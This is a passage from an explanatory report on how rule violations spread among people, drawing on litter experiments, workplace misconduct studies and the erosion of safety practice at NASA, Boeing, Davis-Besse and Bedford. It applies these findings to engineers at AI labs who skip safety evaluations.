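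### Popitz's case for ignorance

According to Keuschnigg and Wolbring, the sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that violations can be kept from spreading when people don't know how often others break the rules. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, in which people became more likely to misbehave after learning how other participants had misbehaved. Likewise, in the threshold model, if all ten engineers in the original group could hide what they did, only the first would skip the test.

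For safety rules, this protection has a serious drawback. If nobody hears about a skipped danger test, the habit of running it may survive, but the model is still released without being tested for that danger. Colleagues who don't know about the gap can't fill it or warn anyone who relies on the results.

Ignorance also protects a rule only when people underestimate how often others break it. If they overestimate it, accurate figures should strengthen the rule. People could easily overestimate it where most of them privately disapprove of shortcuts but think their colleagues accept them, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

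### A single piece of litter

Cialdini and colleagues predicted that one violation could make people more careful. They reasoned that a single piece of litter in a clean place attracts attention, and that people who look around then notice that almost nobody litters there.

In the first test, 139 hospital visitors found a handbill under their windshield wiper in the parking garage. On the way to their cars, some had seen a person drop a similar handbill. In a garage full of litter, 54% of those who had seen this dropped their own, compared with 32% of those who had not. In a clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. Seeing someone litter therefore seemed to encourage littering in the littered garage and discourage it in the clean one. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but neither effect was significant by itself.

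In an amusement park, the researchers gave 358 visitors a handbill just before they turned onto a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already lay. On the empty path, 18% of visitors littered. With one handbill on the ground, 10% did, and about 40% did on the most littered paths. The overall pattern fitted the prediction, but the drop from 18% to 10% could have been due to chance.

So few people litter in a clean place that a further drop is hard to detect. Cialdini and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with more people and more striking litter. They put flyers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and watched whether 484 residents littered them. When the floor was clean, 10.7% littered. When it was clean except for the hollowed-out end of a watermelon, 3.6% littered. When the watermelon lay among a lot of other litter, 26.7% littered.

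This time the drop was significant, with a p-value below 0.01. But few people littered in either group, about 16 of 149 residents on the clean floor and 7 of 193 beside the watermelon. Three more litterers in the second group would have raised the p-value to just above 0.05.

If the drop in littering is real, it supports the idea that people treat others' conduct as evidence. It also contradicts the idea that one more breach adds little harm, since that idea implies people should litter more readily on a floor that already has some litter. But Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged that people may instead dislike anyone who would litter in a clean place, and keep their own flyer to avoid resembling that person.

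In the amusement park, a single piece of litter discouraged littering, but the benefit ended with the second piece, and littering then increased as more accumulated. The researchers concluded that the best protection was to start with a clean place and clean it often, rather than leave litter around as a deterrent.

Later research has cast doubt on the drop. In 2021, Bergquist and colleagues repeated Cialdini and colleagues' work and again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones, but this time a single piece of litter increased littering. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, likewise says that even one piece can lead people to litter. Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed people online videos of clean and littered places and found partial support for the original idea. Participants expected more disapproval for littering where there was one piece of litter than where there was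 a lot. However, they only reported their expectations and didn't have to decide what to do with a real flyer.

### Seeing someone put it right

There is better evidence that people become more careful when they see someone object to a breach or repair it. Cialdini and colleagues found some of it by accident. On a windy day during their parking garage experiment, the litter blew into a line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there. That day, almost nobody littered after seeing a handbill dropped, although most people in the same condition had done so on earlier days.

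The researchers then alternated, every two hours, between litter swept into three large piles and litter scattered across the floor. Among visitors who saw a person drop a handbill, 45% littered when the litter was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. Among those who did not see this, the figures were 33% and 29%. The same litter was on the floor in both conditions, but the piles showed that somebody disapproved of it.

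Disapproval also seems to work in a wider range of places than evidence of what most people do. In the experiments in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to the disapproval of littering reduced littering in both clean and littered places. It worked even when people had their chance to litter in a different place from the one where their attention was drawn to the disapproval.

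The Groningen researchers tested whether seeing someone repair disorder also makes people more helpful. In one experiment that Keizer and colleagues reported in 2013, people turned into an alley and found a bicycle that had apparently fallen over. Among those walking alone, 6% picked up the bicycle when garbage bags stood nearby, 20% did in a clean alley, and 34% did when they had just seen someone drop an empty soda can and pick it up again.

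In another experiment, a person holding a bicycle dropped a bag of oranges as someone approached. On a clean street, 40% of passers-by picked up at least one. After seeing someone drop a can and pick it up, 64% helped. After just passing an apparent resident sweeping up other people's litter, 82% did.

People helped more after seeing a lapse corrected than when there had been no lapse. Keizer and colleagues concluded that authorities should clean up while people are watching, because seeing someone sweep a street is clearer evidence that others respect rules than seeing a street that is already clean.

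A simpler possible explanation is that people copied the action without becoming more respectful of rules in general, since picking up a can and sweeping a street are both quite similar to picking up oranges. The size of the effect is also doubtful, because Volker's large replication, which included these experiments, found smaller effects overall.

### Does restating the rule help?

Keizer and colleagues suspected that a sign can backfire if people are visibly ignoring it. A sign makes people think about the rule, but it may also make them notice that others have broken it. To test this, the researchers again put flyers on bicycles in a Groningen alley and counted how many people took the flyer away.

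| Condition of the alley | Sign | Took the flyer away without the sign | Took it away with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littered | No littering | 39% | 30% |
| Graffiti on the walls | No graffiti | 37% | 28% |
| Clean | No littering | 53% | 61% |
| Clean | No graffiti | 53% | 68% |

The sign against graffiti widened the gap between the clean alley and the graffitied one from 16 percentage points to 40. The original Groningen graffiti experiment had a similar sign in both conditions, which may be one reason its effect was so large.

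The evidence that signs backfire is weaker. The first comparisons, with about 75 people in each group, gave no clear result, so the researchers roughly doubled the size of the groups. Adding people after an unclear first result makes a false positive more likely. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a change in the expected direction. On a standard two-sided test, both nine-point drops have p-values of about 0.09.

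In *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, Wicherts and Bakker pointed to a very similar study that did not support the idea that signs worsen the effect of visible violations. The Groningen group replied in *Doing field studies* (2014) and stressed that cumulative results from replications in different settings matter.

Other research suggests that signs are harmless or useful. In *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter*, Reiter and Samuel (1980) tested combinations of signs and litter on six levels of a city parking garage and found that signs reduced littering overall. Keizer and colleagues (2008) cited that study as evidence that a sign works better in a clean place than in a littered one. In Dear-Ferguson's online experiments, a sign did not change what people thought others did or approved of. Where breaches are common, it is probably safer to expect a reminder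 to achieve little than to do harm.

### When would a skipped evaluation spread?

All of this evidence comes from studies of litter, letters and traffic lights, so we can only infer how it applies to AI labs. Still, it suggests what to look for when someone skips an evaluation, a test the lab runs on a model before release.

The lab's record probably matters most. If every earlier model went through the full biology test, staff may see one omission as an exception. It might even remind them how reliably others run the test, although the failed replication makes this effect hard to rely on. After three omissions in five releases, a new engineer reading the old reports will see that skipping the test is common. A first omission at a lab known for strictness could still have a large effect, because staff did not expect it and may decide that the lab takes its rules less seriously than they thought.

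What happens after a violation could reverse its effect. Suppose the team runs the missing test two weeks late, then tells colleagues that it had skipped the test and what it found. Those colleagues see the lapse and its repair together, like the passers-by who saw someone drop a can and pick it up. If the team quietly adds the results to a file, colleagues who noticed the gap may never learn that the team ran the test. If nobody runs the test and the team faces no consequences, colleagues have reason to think that skipping tests won't hurt their careers.

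A manager responding to violations could draw attention either to the violations or to the disapproval of them. If the manager writes in an email that four of the last six teams missed the testing deadline, the other teams learn that missing it is normal. They learn that people with authority object if the manager instead explains that the release committee sent two reports back as incomplete.

Keuschnigg and Wolbring's theory predicts that other people's shortcuts will influence an engineer less when the engineer has more at stake. An engineer who thinks a shortcut is trivial may do what others appear to do. One who must sign a statement to a regulator that the test is complete has more reason to find out what the law requires and what the penalty is.

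Staff may also believe that skipping one more test makes no difference. This is usually a mistake when the tests cover different dangers, since skipping a biology test doesn't make it safer to skip a cyberattack test. The belief is more tempting when the harms overlap. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without testing it, an engineer may feel that testing their own model protects nobody.

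The reaction probably also depends on who skipped the test. If people kept their flyers because they did not want to resemble a litterer, the effect depended on their low opinion of whoever had littered. An engineer may react that way when a careless contractor skips a test. When a respected senior researcher skips one, colleagues are more likely to assume there was a good reason and do the same.

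## Does rule-breaking spread between colleagues at work?

Rule-breaking seems to spread between colleagues, but the best workplace estimates are much smaller than the increases seen among strangers in Groningen. Financial advisers became over a third more likely to commit misconduct when a merger gave them colleagues with a record of it. But police in Dallas showed no sign of picking up misconduct from the officers they answered calls with. None of this evidence comes from AI labs.

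### Why similar colleagues may not be copying each other

Suppose two engineers on the same release team both cut their safety tests short. One may have copied the other. Or a manager who likes people who work fast may have hired both. Or each may have faced the same launch date without knowing what the other was doing. The lab's records would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Moving one engineer to another team might help if one copied the other, but would do nothing if both were responding to the launch date.

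Even when colleagues influence each other, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. A team's average behavior consists of its members' behavior, so the two move together, like a person and their mirror image, whether or not the team changes anyone. To get around this, a researcher needs to know how the colleagues behaved before they met, and the colleagues must have met for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

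Researchers who study real misconduct at work usually can't stage a violation, as experimenters working with strangers can, so they look for events that happened to change who works with whom.

### Financial advisers after a merger

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers between American financial advisory firms to study whether misconduct spreads between colleagues. Suppose two merging firms both have offices in Atlanta and Boston, and the only advisers with a history of misconduct work in one firm's Atlanta office. When the offices in each city combine, the other firm's Atlanta advisers gain colleagues with a record of misconduct, while its Boston advisers don't. Both groups chose the same employer and worked under the same company rules, so a later difference in their misconduct is hard to attribute to their choice of employer or to those rules.

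Dimmock et al. found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. They counted substantiated customer complaints, for example about trading without permission or trading excessively to earn commissions. The new colleagues' misconduct took place before the two groups met, which deals with the reflection problem, the difficulty of telling who influenced whom.

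That is a large increase in a small risk. An earlier version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's working paper *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2015), covered 483 mergers and found that 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase would raise the number of offenders from about 18 in every 1,000 advisers to about 25.

To check whether the result was due to chance, the researchers ran 5,000 simulations that placed each adviser in a random office of the merged firm. None produced an effect even half as large as the real one. The effect also held when they compared offices of the same firm in the same county.

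The effect was about as strong among the buyer's own advisers as among advisers from the firm that was bought. This makes bad office management a less likely explanation, because advisers from the bought firm usually move into the buyer's offices, so a badly run office should affect them most. However, a combined office could still pick up lax habits from either firm.

Dimmock and Gerken's *Research* (2018), a *Harvard Business Review* article, gave a "social multiplier" of 1.59, meaning that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases on average. This number warrants caution because it equals 1 ÷ (1 − 0.37), which would be correct if each case directly caused 0.37 more cases, but the 0.37 is a 37% increase in risk. Among 20 advisers who each have a 1.8% risk over three years, that increase adds only about 0.13 cases.

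### Police in London, Dallas and Chicago

In 2019 the behavioral economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart published a study of about 35,000 officers and staff in London's Metropolitan Police. They followed those who moved between working groups from 2011 to 2014 and tracked allegations of misconduct against them and their peers. According to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*, a 10% increase in the proportion of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct raised that officer's chance of misconduct over the next three months by nearly 8%.

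In London, misconduct also fell when a group had fewer offenders. Dimmock and Gerken were less hopeful about advisers. They wrote that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones, in an article reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*.

Researchers looked for the same effect in Dallas and did not find it. They recorded which of 3,475 officers answered emergency calls together in 2013 and 2014, and whether an officer's recent partners had broken rules on the day they worked together. Each additional recent call with a rule-breaker was associated with a 19% lower rate of misconduct, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 11%.

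The London and Dallas results may differ because the researchers measured different things. Members of a London working group could see each other for months, while Dallas officers might share a single call. Most of the Dallas breaches were also administrative, such as violating the sick-leave policy or the rules on second jobs, and an officer on the same call would rarely notice those and so could rarely follow the example. The London figures might also be too high if supervisors watch a group more closely after a known offender joins it, since that could produce more allegations even if conduct stayed the same.

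In Chicago, a lottery decides which training class each police recruit joins, so recruits can't choose like-minded classmates. *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* (Frake and Harmon, 2023) compared 11,121 officers from 266 classes by how many complaints their classmates drew during training. An increase of one standard deviation in classmates' complaints, about 25 in a class of about 50 people, led to about 5% more complaints against the officer over the rest of their career. The effect shrank over the first decade and then held steady.

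The lottery keeps people from choosing similar colleagues, but it doesn't fully remove the reflection problem. The classmates drew these complaints after the class had formed, so a troublesome recruit could have influenced the others' behavior, though one person probably has little influence on a class of 50. Frake and Harmon also noted that classmates may stay in touch, so the lasting effect might come from continuing friendships as well as from training.

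Another Chicago analysis, reported in Pacific Standard's *Abusive Behavior May Be Contagious Among Police*, found that officers who had worked with colleagues accused of excessive force were more likely to face similar complaints later. This evidence is weaker because officers who work together also tend to work the same streets and shifts.

### Shortcuts at garages and sinks

An engineer who shortens a safety test is more like a vehicle inspector than a fraudster, because the engineer and the inspector both test something that their employer or customer wants to pass. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) examined over three million vehicle emissions tests done by privately run garages in a northern US state in 2003 and 2004. A mechanic could get a high-emission car through by making temporary adjustments or by testing a cleaner car in its place.

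Pierce and Snyder focused on inspectors who worked at more than one garage. They estimated each garage's leniency from other inspectors' tests there, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage. Inspectors' pass rates moved toward a new garage's rate almost as soon as they started there. The shift was greatest at large garages and chains, and smallest among inspectors who did many tests. Inspectors still differed from one another wherever they worked.

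A high pass rate doesn't prove cheating, but there is other evidence that inspectors manipulated results. In Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing under a stricter standard passed as soon as it took effect.

The study compares the same inspector at different garages, so differences in personal honesty can't explain the result, but shared pressure can. A garage owner who wants repeat business may encourage every inspector to be lenient, and a new inspector may go along without ever seeing a colleague cheat. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found evidence of this kind of pressure in 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Inspections were more lenient at garages that faced more competition.

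Skipping handwashing is a common shortcut in hospitals. In *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003) observed 721 times when staff should have cleaned their hands, before and after a hospital moved to a new building. The odds that a worker would wash were about one-fifth as high when a senior colleague or peer in the room did not. A worker who would otherwise wash half the time would then wash about 17% of the time.

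This is the largest effect in these workplace studies and also one of the least certain, because the people in the room were in the same situation. An emergency could have kept all of them from the sink. Compliance was 23% in the new building and 53% in the old one, even though the new building had better access to sinks, so making the rule easier to follow was not enough to raise compliance.

### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

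Managers who break rules seem to influence employees most while they control something the employees want. Frake and Harmon found good evidence of this in the Chicago police, where most officers got a new supervising sergeant every January. The sergeant monitored them for a year and wrote their annual review. When the new sergeant had one standard deviation more past complaints, complaints against the officer rose by 7% to 8%. The effect weakened after the officer moved to another sergeant.

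An officer's review month depended on when they had joined the force. Before the review, having a sergeant with more past complaints raised an officer's own complaints by about 12%. Afterward, the estimated increase was 3% or 4%, which could have been chance. Frake and Harmon concluded that some officers were adapting to what they thought their reviewer wanted. If officers had mainly been picking up the sergeant's habits, the effect should have grown during the year.

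The sergeant had a larger effect on newer officers. Frake and Harmon estimate it at about 19% for an officer just starting out and 11% for one with ten years' service.

The advisers seem to have responded more to their peers than to supervisors. Dimmock and colleagues found no significant additional effect when a new office included a supervisor with a record, and excluding supervisors from the sample barely changed the main result. But they counted anyone who had passed the supervisors' exams as a supervisor, whether or not that person was the adviser's boss, so the test could easily have missed the influence of an actual manager. *The Distinct Role of Peers and Supervisors*, a cross-national police survey, also found that fair treatment by peers affected how officers expected to treat the public more than fair treatment by supervisors did.

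Lankford and colleagues' main result combined senior staff with peers, so it doesn't show whether seniority made a difference. Interviews suggest it can. Some staff in *Understanding Hand Hygiene Behavior in a Public Hospital in Benin* appeared to copy the poor habits of physicians they saw at work. In *Hand hygiene behavior among Sri Lankan medical students during COVID-19 pandemic*, twelve interviewees described senior physicians as good examples, but some students also picked up bad habits from junior staff. These accounts rely on people's own sense of whom they follow, which may be wrong.

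In an AI lab, this makes a team lead who decides on promotions a bigger concern than a famous researcher in another department. Staff may well copy the famous researcher too, but there is little evidence that prestige alone leads people to copy rule-breaking.

### Imitation, technique or impunity?

Colleagues can teach each other how to break a rule as well as make breaking it seem acceptable. Dimmock and colleagues reported that after regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry, many of its advisers joined other firms, where their new coworkers soon began committing similar frauds. In Chicago, police officers' violations tended to resemble those of their sergeant, especially for illegal searches and criminal misconduct. Either learning a technique or simple imitation could explain both patterns.

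Learning how to break a rule can't fully explain why rule-breaking spreads. Library workers hired by Goerg and colleagues were more likely to take pens after reading about tax evasion, although the reading taught them nothing about taking pens. In the laboratory experiments, the researchers estimated that people who had seen someone cheat gave less weight to what others considered appropriate. In Chicago, police recruits whose training classmates drew many complaints about the use of force later drew more of these complaints themselves, as well as more complaints about illegal searches and verbal abuse. These are signs of both a same-norm and a cross-norm effect.

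The emissions inspectors changed their behavior almost immediately, so they probably didn't need to be taught. They may have wanted to please a new employer, or seen what colleagues were doing without being punished. The Chicago reviews also point to rewards and penalties, because officers stopped following their sergeant's example around the time it stopped being useful to them.

It is harder to say whether punishing the first offender would have stopped the spread, because none of these studies compared punished offenders with unpunished ones. Dimmock and Gerken counted only cases in which the adviser had paid a settlement of at least $10,000 or lost an arbitration. Misconduct spread from these advisers even though it had already cost them money. But they were still working as advisers, so a new colleague could have concluded that the penalty was bearable.

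### How an AI lab compares

AI researchers change employers and projects fairly often, and they can bring their habits with them. The emissions study suggests that someone who arrives from a careless lab will mostly adapt to the new team, and so will a careful person who joins a careless team. A group that arrives together may not adapt in the same way. Dimmock and colleagues found some evidence that the larger of two merging offices had more influence on the smaller one, but the result was statistically weak. By this reasoning, a lab that acquires a startup and keeps its team together is more likely to pick up the team's bad habits than one that hires the same people separately.

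Shortcuts may also spread from one lab to another. In *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018) found that companies were more prone to financial misconduct when neighboring companies, especially those of similar size, had higher rates of it. They thought influence between companies was a likelier cause than regional differences in enforcement. Several leading AI labs are based in the San Francisco Bay Area and compete for the same staff. They also compete for customers, so two labs that shorten their tests in the same month may be responding to the same pressure rather than copying each other.

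People on a release team probably work more closely together than financial advisers, who mostly serve their own clients. A release team also shares code, which gives shortcuts a way to spread that the other workplaces lack and that doesn't require anyone's attitude to the rules to change. If one engineer saves a shortened danger test in the shared files, the next engineer may run it without knowing that it is incomplete.

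Outsiders can often detect the violations in these studies. An adviser's client notices missing money, a member of the public complains about a police officer, and a state can retest a car. But someone who uses an AI model can't tell whether the company finished its biology test. The lab's logs might show that, but even good records could fail to reveal whether violations spread. In a lab of 200 people, serious violations at the advisers' rate would mean three or four offenders in three years. A 37% increase would bring that to about five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Spreading would be easier to detect in minor shortcuts if they are as common as skipped handwashing.

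Harm from a skipped safety test might come months after release, or never. Hand-washing is similar, because most lapses infect nobody, and when a patient does fall ill, the infection is hard to trace to one person. So a nurse who copies a colleague's lapse, or an engineer who copies a colleague's shortened test, will usually see nothing go wrong.

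## How did safety rules erode in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power?

When people repeatedly break a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, they may stop thinking of their behavior as a breach. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Investigators have found similar histories behind several later accidents. Flight recorder data have also shown that business jet pilots often leave a required check unfinished. This usually causes no harm, but nobody knows how often a tolerated breach ends in disaster.

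### How damaged seals became normal

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. On that unusually cold morning, a joint in the right booster failed, and the escaping hot gas destroyed the shuttle.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, which the design did not allow for. At first they treated the erosion as an anomaly that needed an explanation. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that they ran tests, thought they knew what had happened and flew again. The next launch went well, but the damage returned a few launches later.

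The engineers also tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, and the second had always held. NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

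Further damage did little to change this view. Vaughan explained why in *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When something worse happened, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion was so frequent that they took it as a sign the machine was working as predicted.

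One such warning came in January 1985, after a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. Hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the second O-ring was undamaged and such weather was rare in Florida, so the work had low priority.

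A year later, forecasters predicted unprecedented cold for Challenger's launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by phone for two and a half hours. The engineers could not prove that the cold made the launch unsafe, because nobody had done the tests. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had required the contractor to prove the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. The lack of data therefore counted against the engineers, although it was a good reason to wait.

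This happened without concealment, since everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. Before each launch, a four-level Flight Readiness Review examined the engineers' assessments and confirmed that the shuttle could fly. According to Vaughan's account in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, staff followed every prescribed procedure.

Unlike the cyclists in Groningen, who could see that somebody had ignored a rule, NASA's staff saw colleagues obeying a process that kept permitting more damage. A person who would never imitate a rule-breaker could still approve the next launch, because the last approval was a legitimate precedent. In an AI lab, a release committee might accept one unexplained test result for good reasons, and a later team might cite that decision to justify accepting a slightly worse one, without either group breaking the lab's rules.

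### Four conditions that let standards slip

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies, lists four conditions that recur in such cases: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened oversight.

Production pressure is the demand to deliver on time and within budget. NASA had to keep to its schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It still grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not stop flying to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. This pressure probably matters most when it is unclear whether a problem is dangerous, because the drawbacks of delay are definite and its benefits are hard to demonstrate.

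Treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety creates false assurance. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If every launch had carried a 3% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 48% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. Those 24 successes were too few to show whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous, but they could make an engineer who asked for a delay look overcautious.

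Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure can keep people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even when no one hides bad news. Senior NASA managers relied on project teams for engineering information, and presentations became shorter as they moved up through the review. The managers knew that O-rings eroded but could easily miss how little testing supported the claim that the erosion was safe.

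Oversight was also weak. NASA's safety staff relied on the organization they were supposed to check for their funding and authority, and the agency cut their numbers while adding flights. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. Safety staff usually heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers classed it as serious.

These conditions can reinforce one another. A long run of successful flights makes safety staff look like an unnecessary expense, and after staff cuts, fewer people remain to question whether the flights were as safe as they seemed.

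### What NASA had kept when it lost Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding such debris. Yet on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions with available images.

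The largest pieces of foam came from a ramp, shaped by hand, near where the external fuel tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this ramp had lost foam six times before Columbia's final flight.

| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Declared an anomaly, then closed the case after repairing the shuttle's tiles |
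| January 1990 | Part of a larger patch of damage | Made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas, and closed the case |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
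| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Set a deadline for action after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's flight |

An anomaly was supposed to hold up the next launch until the responsible team had resolved it or shown that it did not threaten the crew or vehicle. In 1983 NASA met this requirement by repairing the damage from the foam, although its paperwork did not mention correcting the cause. The two conclusions from 1992 also mean different things. An accepted risk is a danger that the organization has decided to live with, whereas an event that is not a safety issue poses no danger.

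After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, redesigned the booster joint and created a safety office at headquarters. The presidential commission had recommended giving this office direct authority over all safety work, but NASA did not do so. Each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. NASA also stopped describing the shuttle as "operational" in the sense that an airliner is, but kept planning as though it could launch on or near any chosen date.

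Outside pressure helped undo the reforms. The shuttle program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. The agency hired more safety staff after Challenger but later cut them. The Board concluded that by the time of Columbia's final flight, schedule pressure had returned, along with a "silent safety program" and too little concern about unexpected performance.

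The burden of proof had again shifted onto the engineers. They learned of the foam strike the day after launch, and many worried about it, but they could not prove that it was dangerous, just as the Thiokol engineers had been unable to prove that cold was. Managers relied on earlier reviews that had declared foam safe on the basis of incomplete analysis and too few tests.

The Columbia Board's use of Vaughan's concepts is weak confirmation of her theory, because she worked on the Board's staff. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The foam records are better evidence, because NASA had closed its cases on the foam losses of June 1983, January 1990 and June 1992 more than ten years before the Columbia accident.

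### When regulators rely on companies

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing had updated an old design because this was faster and cheaper than developing a new one and let airlines avoid costly simulator training. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

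The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let authorized Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing's work when it should have been checking it.

The Boeing case is strong evidence of weakened oversight, but it fits normalization of deviance less closely. NASA grew more tolerant of O-ring erosion and foam loss as damaged shuttles came home safely. Boeing expanded the software's role during development, before the new aircraft had any service record, so a history of surviving the same fault can't explain those decisions. Confidence in the older 737 and in the certification system may have had an effect similar to that of the shuttles' safe returns.

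At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, people tolerated a visible problem for years. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel. During several refueling shutdowns, workers found dried acid on the lid of the reactor vessel and left some of it there. They attributed it to leaking joints above the lid, a familiar problem that seemed less urgent. In early 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes in the lid discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel in one place, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressurized water.

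The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. All four conditions were arguably present, since deposits that staff thought they understood hid the true source of the acid. Nobody was hurt, and workers found the hole by chance.

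### Two pilots and 175 takeoffs

Investigators usually have to use documents and interviews to reconstruct how people's habits changed, but after a crash at Bedford, Massachusetts, they had a recording of what the crew had done on earlier flights.

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an airplane is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, as the manufacturer's checklist required. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) found that the crew had not completed this check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in the airplane, and concluded that the omission was habitual and intentional.

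The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and said they could be fired for ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company did not monitor its flight data. It had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly.

The NTSB suspected "procedural drift", a growing gap between written instructions and actual practice. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may begin to think it is unnecessary. The two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so they rarely had a new colleague who might ask why they skipped the check. This explanation is plausible, but the NTSB acknowledged that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' motives, since neither survived.

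A skipped check seldom causes an accident, because something else usually has to go wrong too. If a crew forgot the gust lock once in every 500 flights and never checked the controls, it would still have about a 70% chance of completing 175 flights without attempting a takeoff with the lock on. At Bedford, a mechanism meant to restrict the throttles while the lock was on also failed, letting them move three to four times as far as Gulfstream had intended. After realizing that the lock was on, the pilots still had several seconds in which they could have stopped safely.

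The Bedford crew's habit resembles what NOPSEMA calls a routine violation, although the workplace in this case was only two people. Nobody had approved the habit, and an auditor who compared the flight recordings with the checklist would have found it immediately. At NASA, an auditor would have found signed approvals for flying with damaged O-rings, and would have needed to question the engineering behind them.

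At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association examined how often crews failed to complete required flight-control checks before takeoff. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covered 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 22,458 flights (15.62%) and no valid check on 2,923 (2.03%), for a total of 17.66% of flights that broke the requirement.

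A check counted as partial if any of the required control surfaces did not move fully in both directions, so some of these pilots may have rushed the check rather than deliberately skipped steps. But only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight-data monitoring program, and those operators may be more careful than average. If so, the rate across the industry would be higher.

News of the crash had a limited effect. Flights with no check averaged 2.80% of the total before the crash and 1.47% afterward, but the rate had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. Overall, 17.66% of flights had a partial check or none before the NTSB published its final report, and 17.58% did in the three months after.

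The overall rate was almost the same in January 2013 as in December 2015, although it rose and fell in between, so these figures do not show the industry getting steadily worse. Some crews may have become more careless while others improved or retired, or the level of carelessness may have been stable for years. The Bedford pilots left the check incomplete far more often than most crews, but many others did so too.

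### How often does drift end harmlessly?

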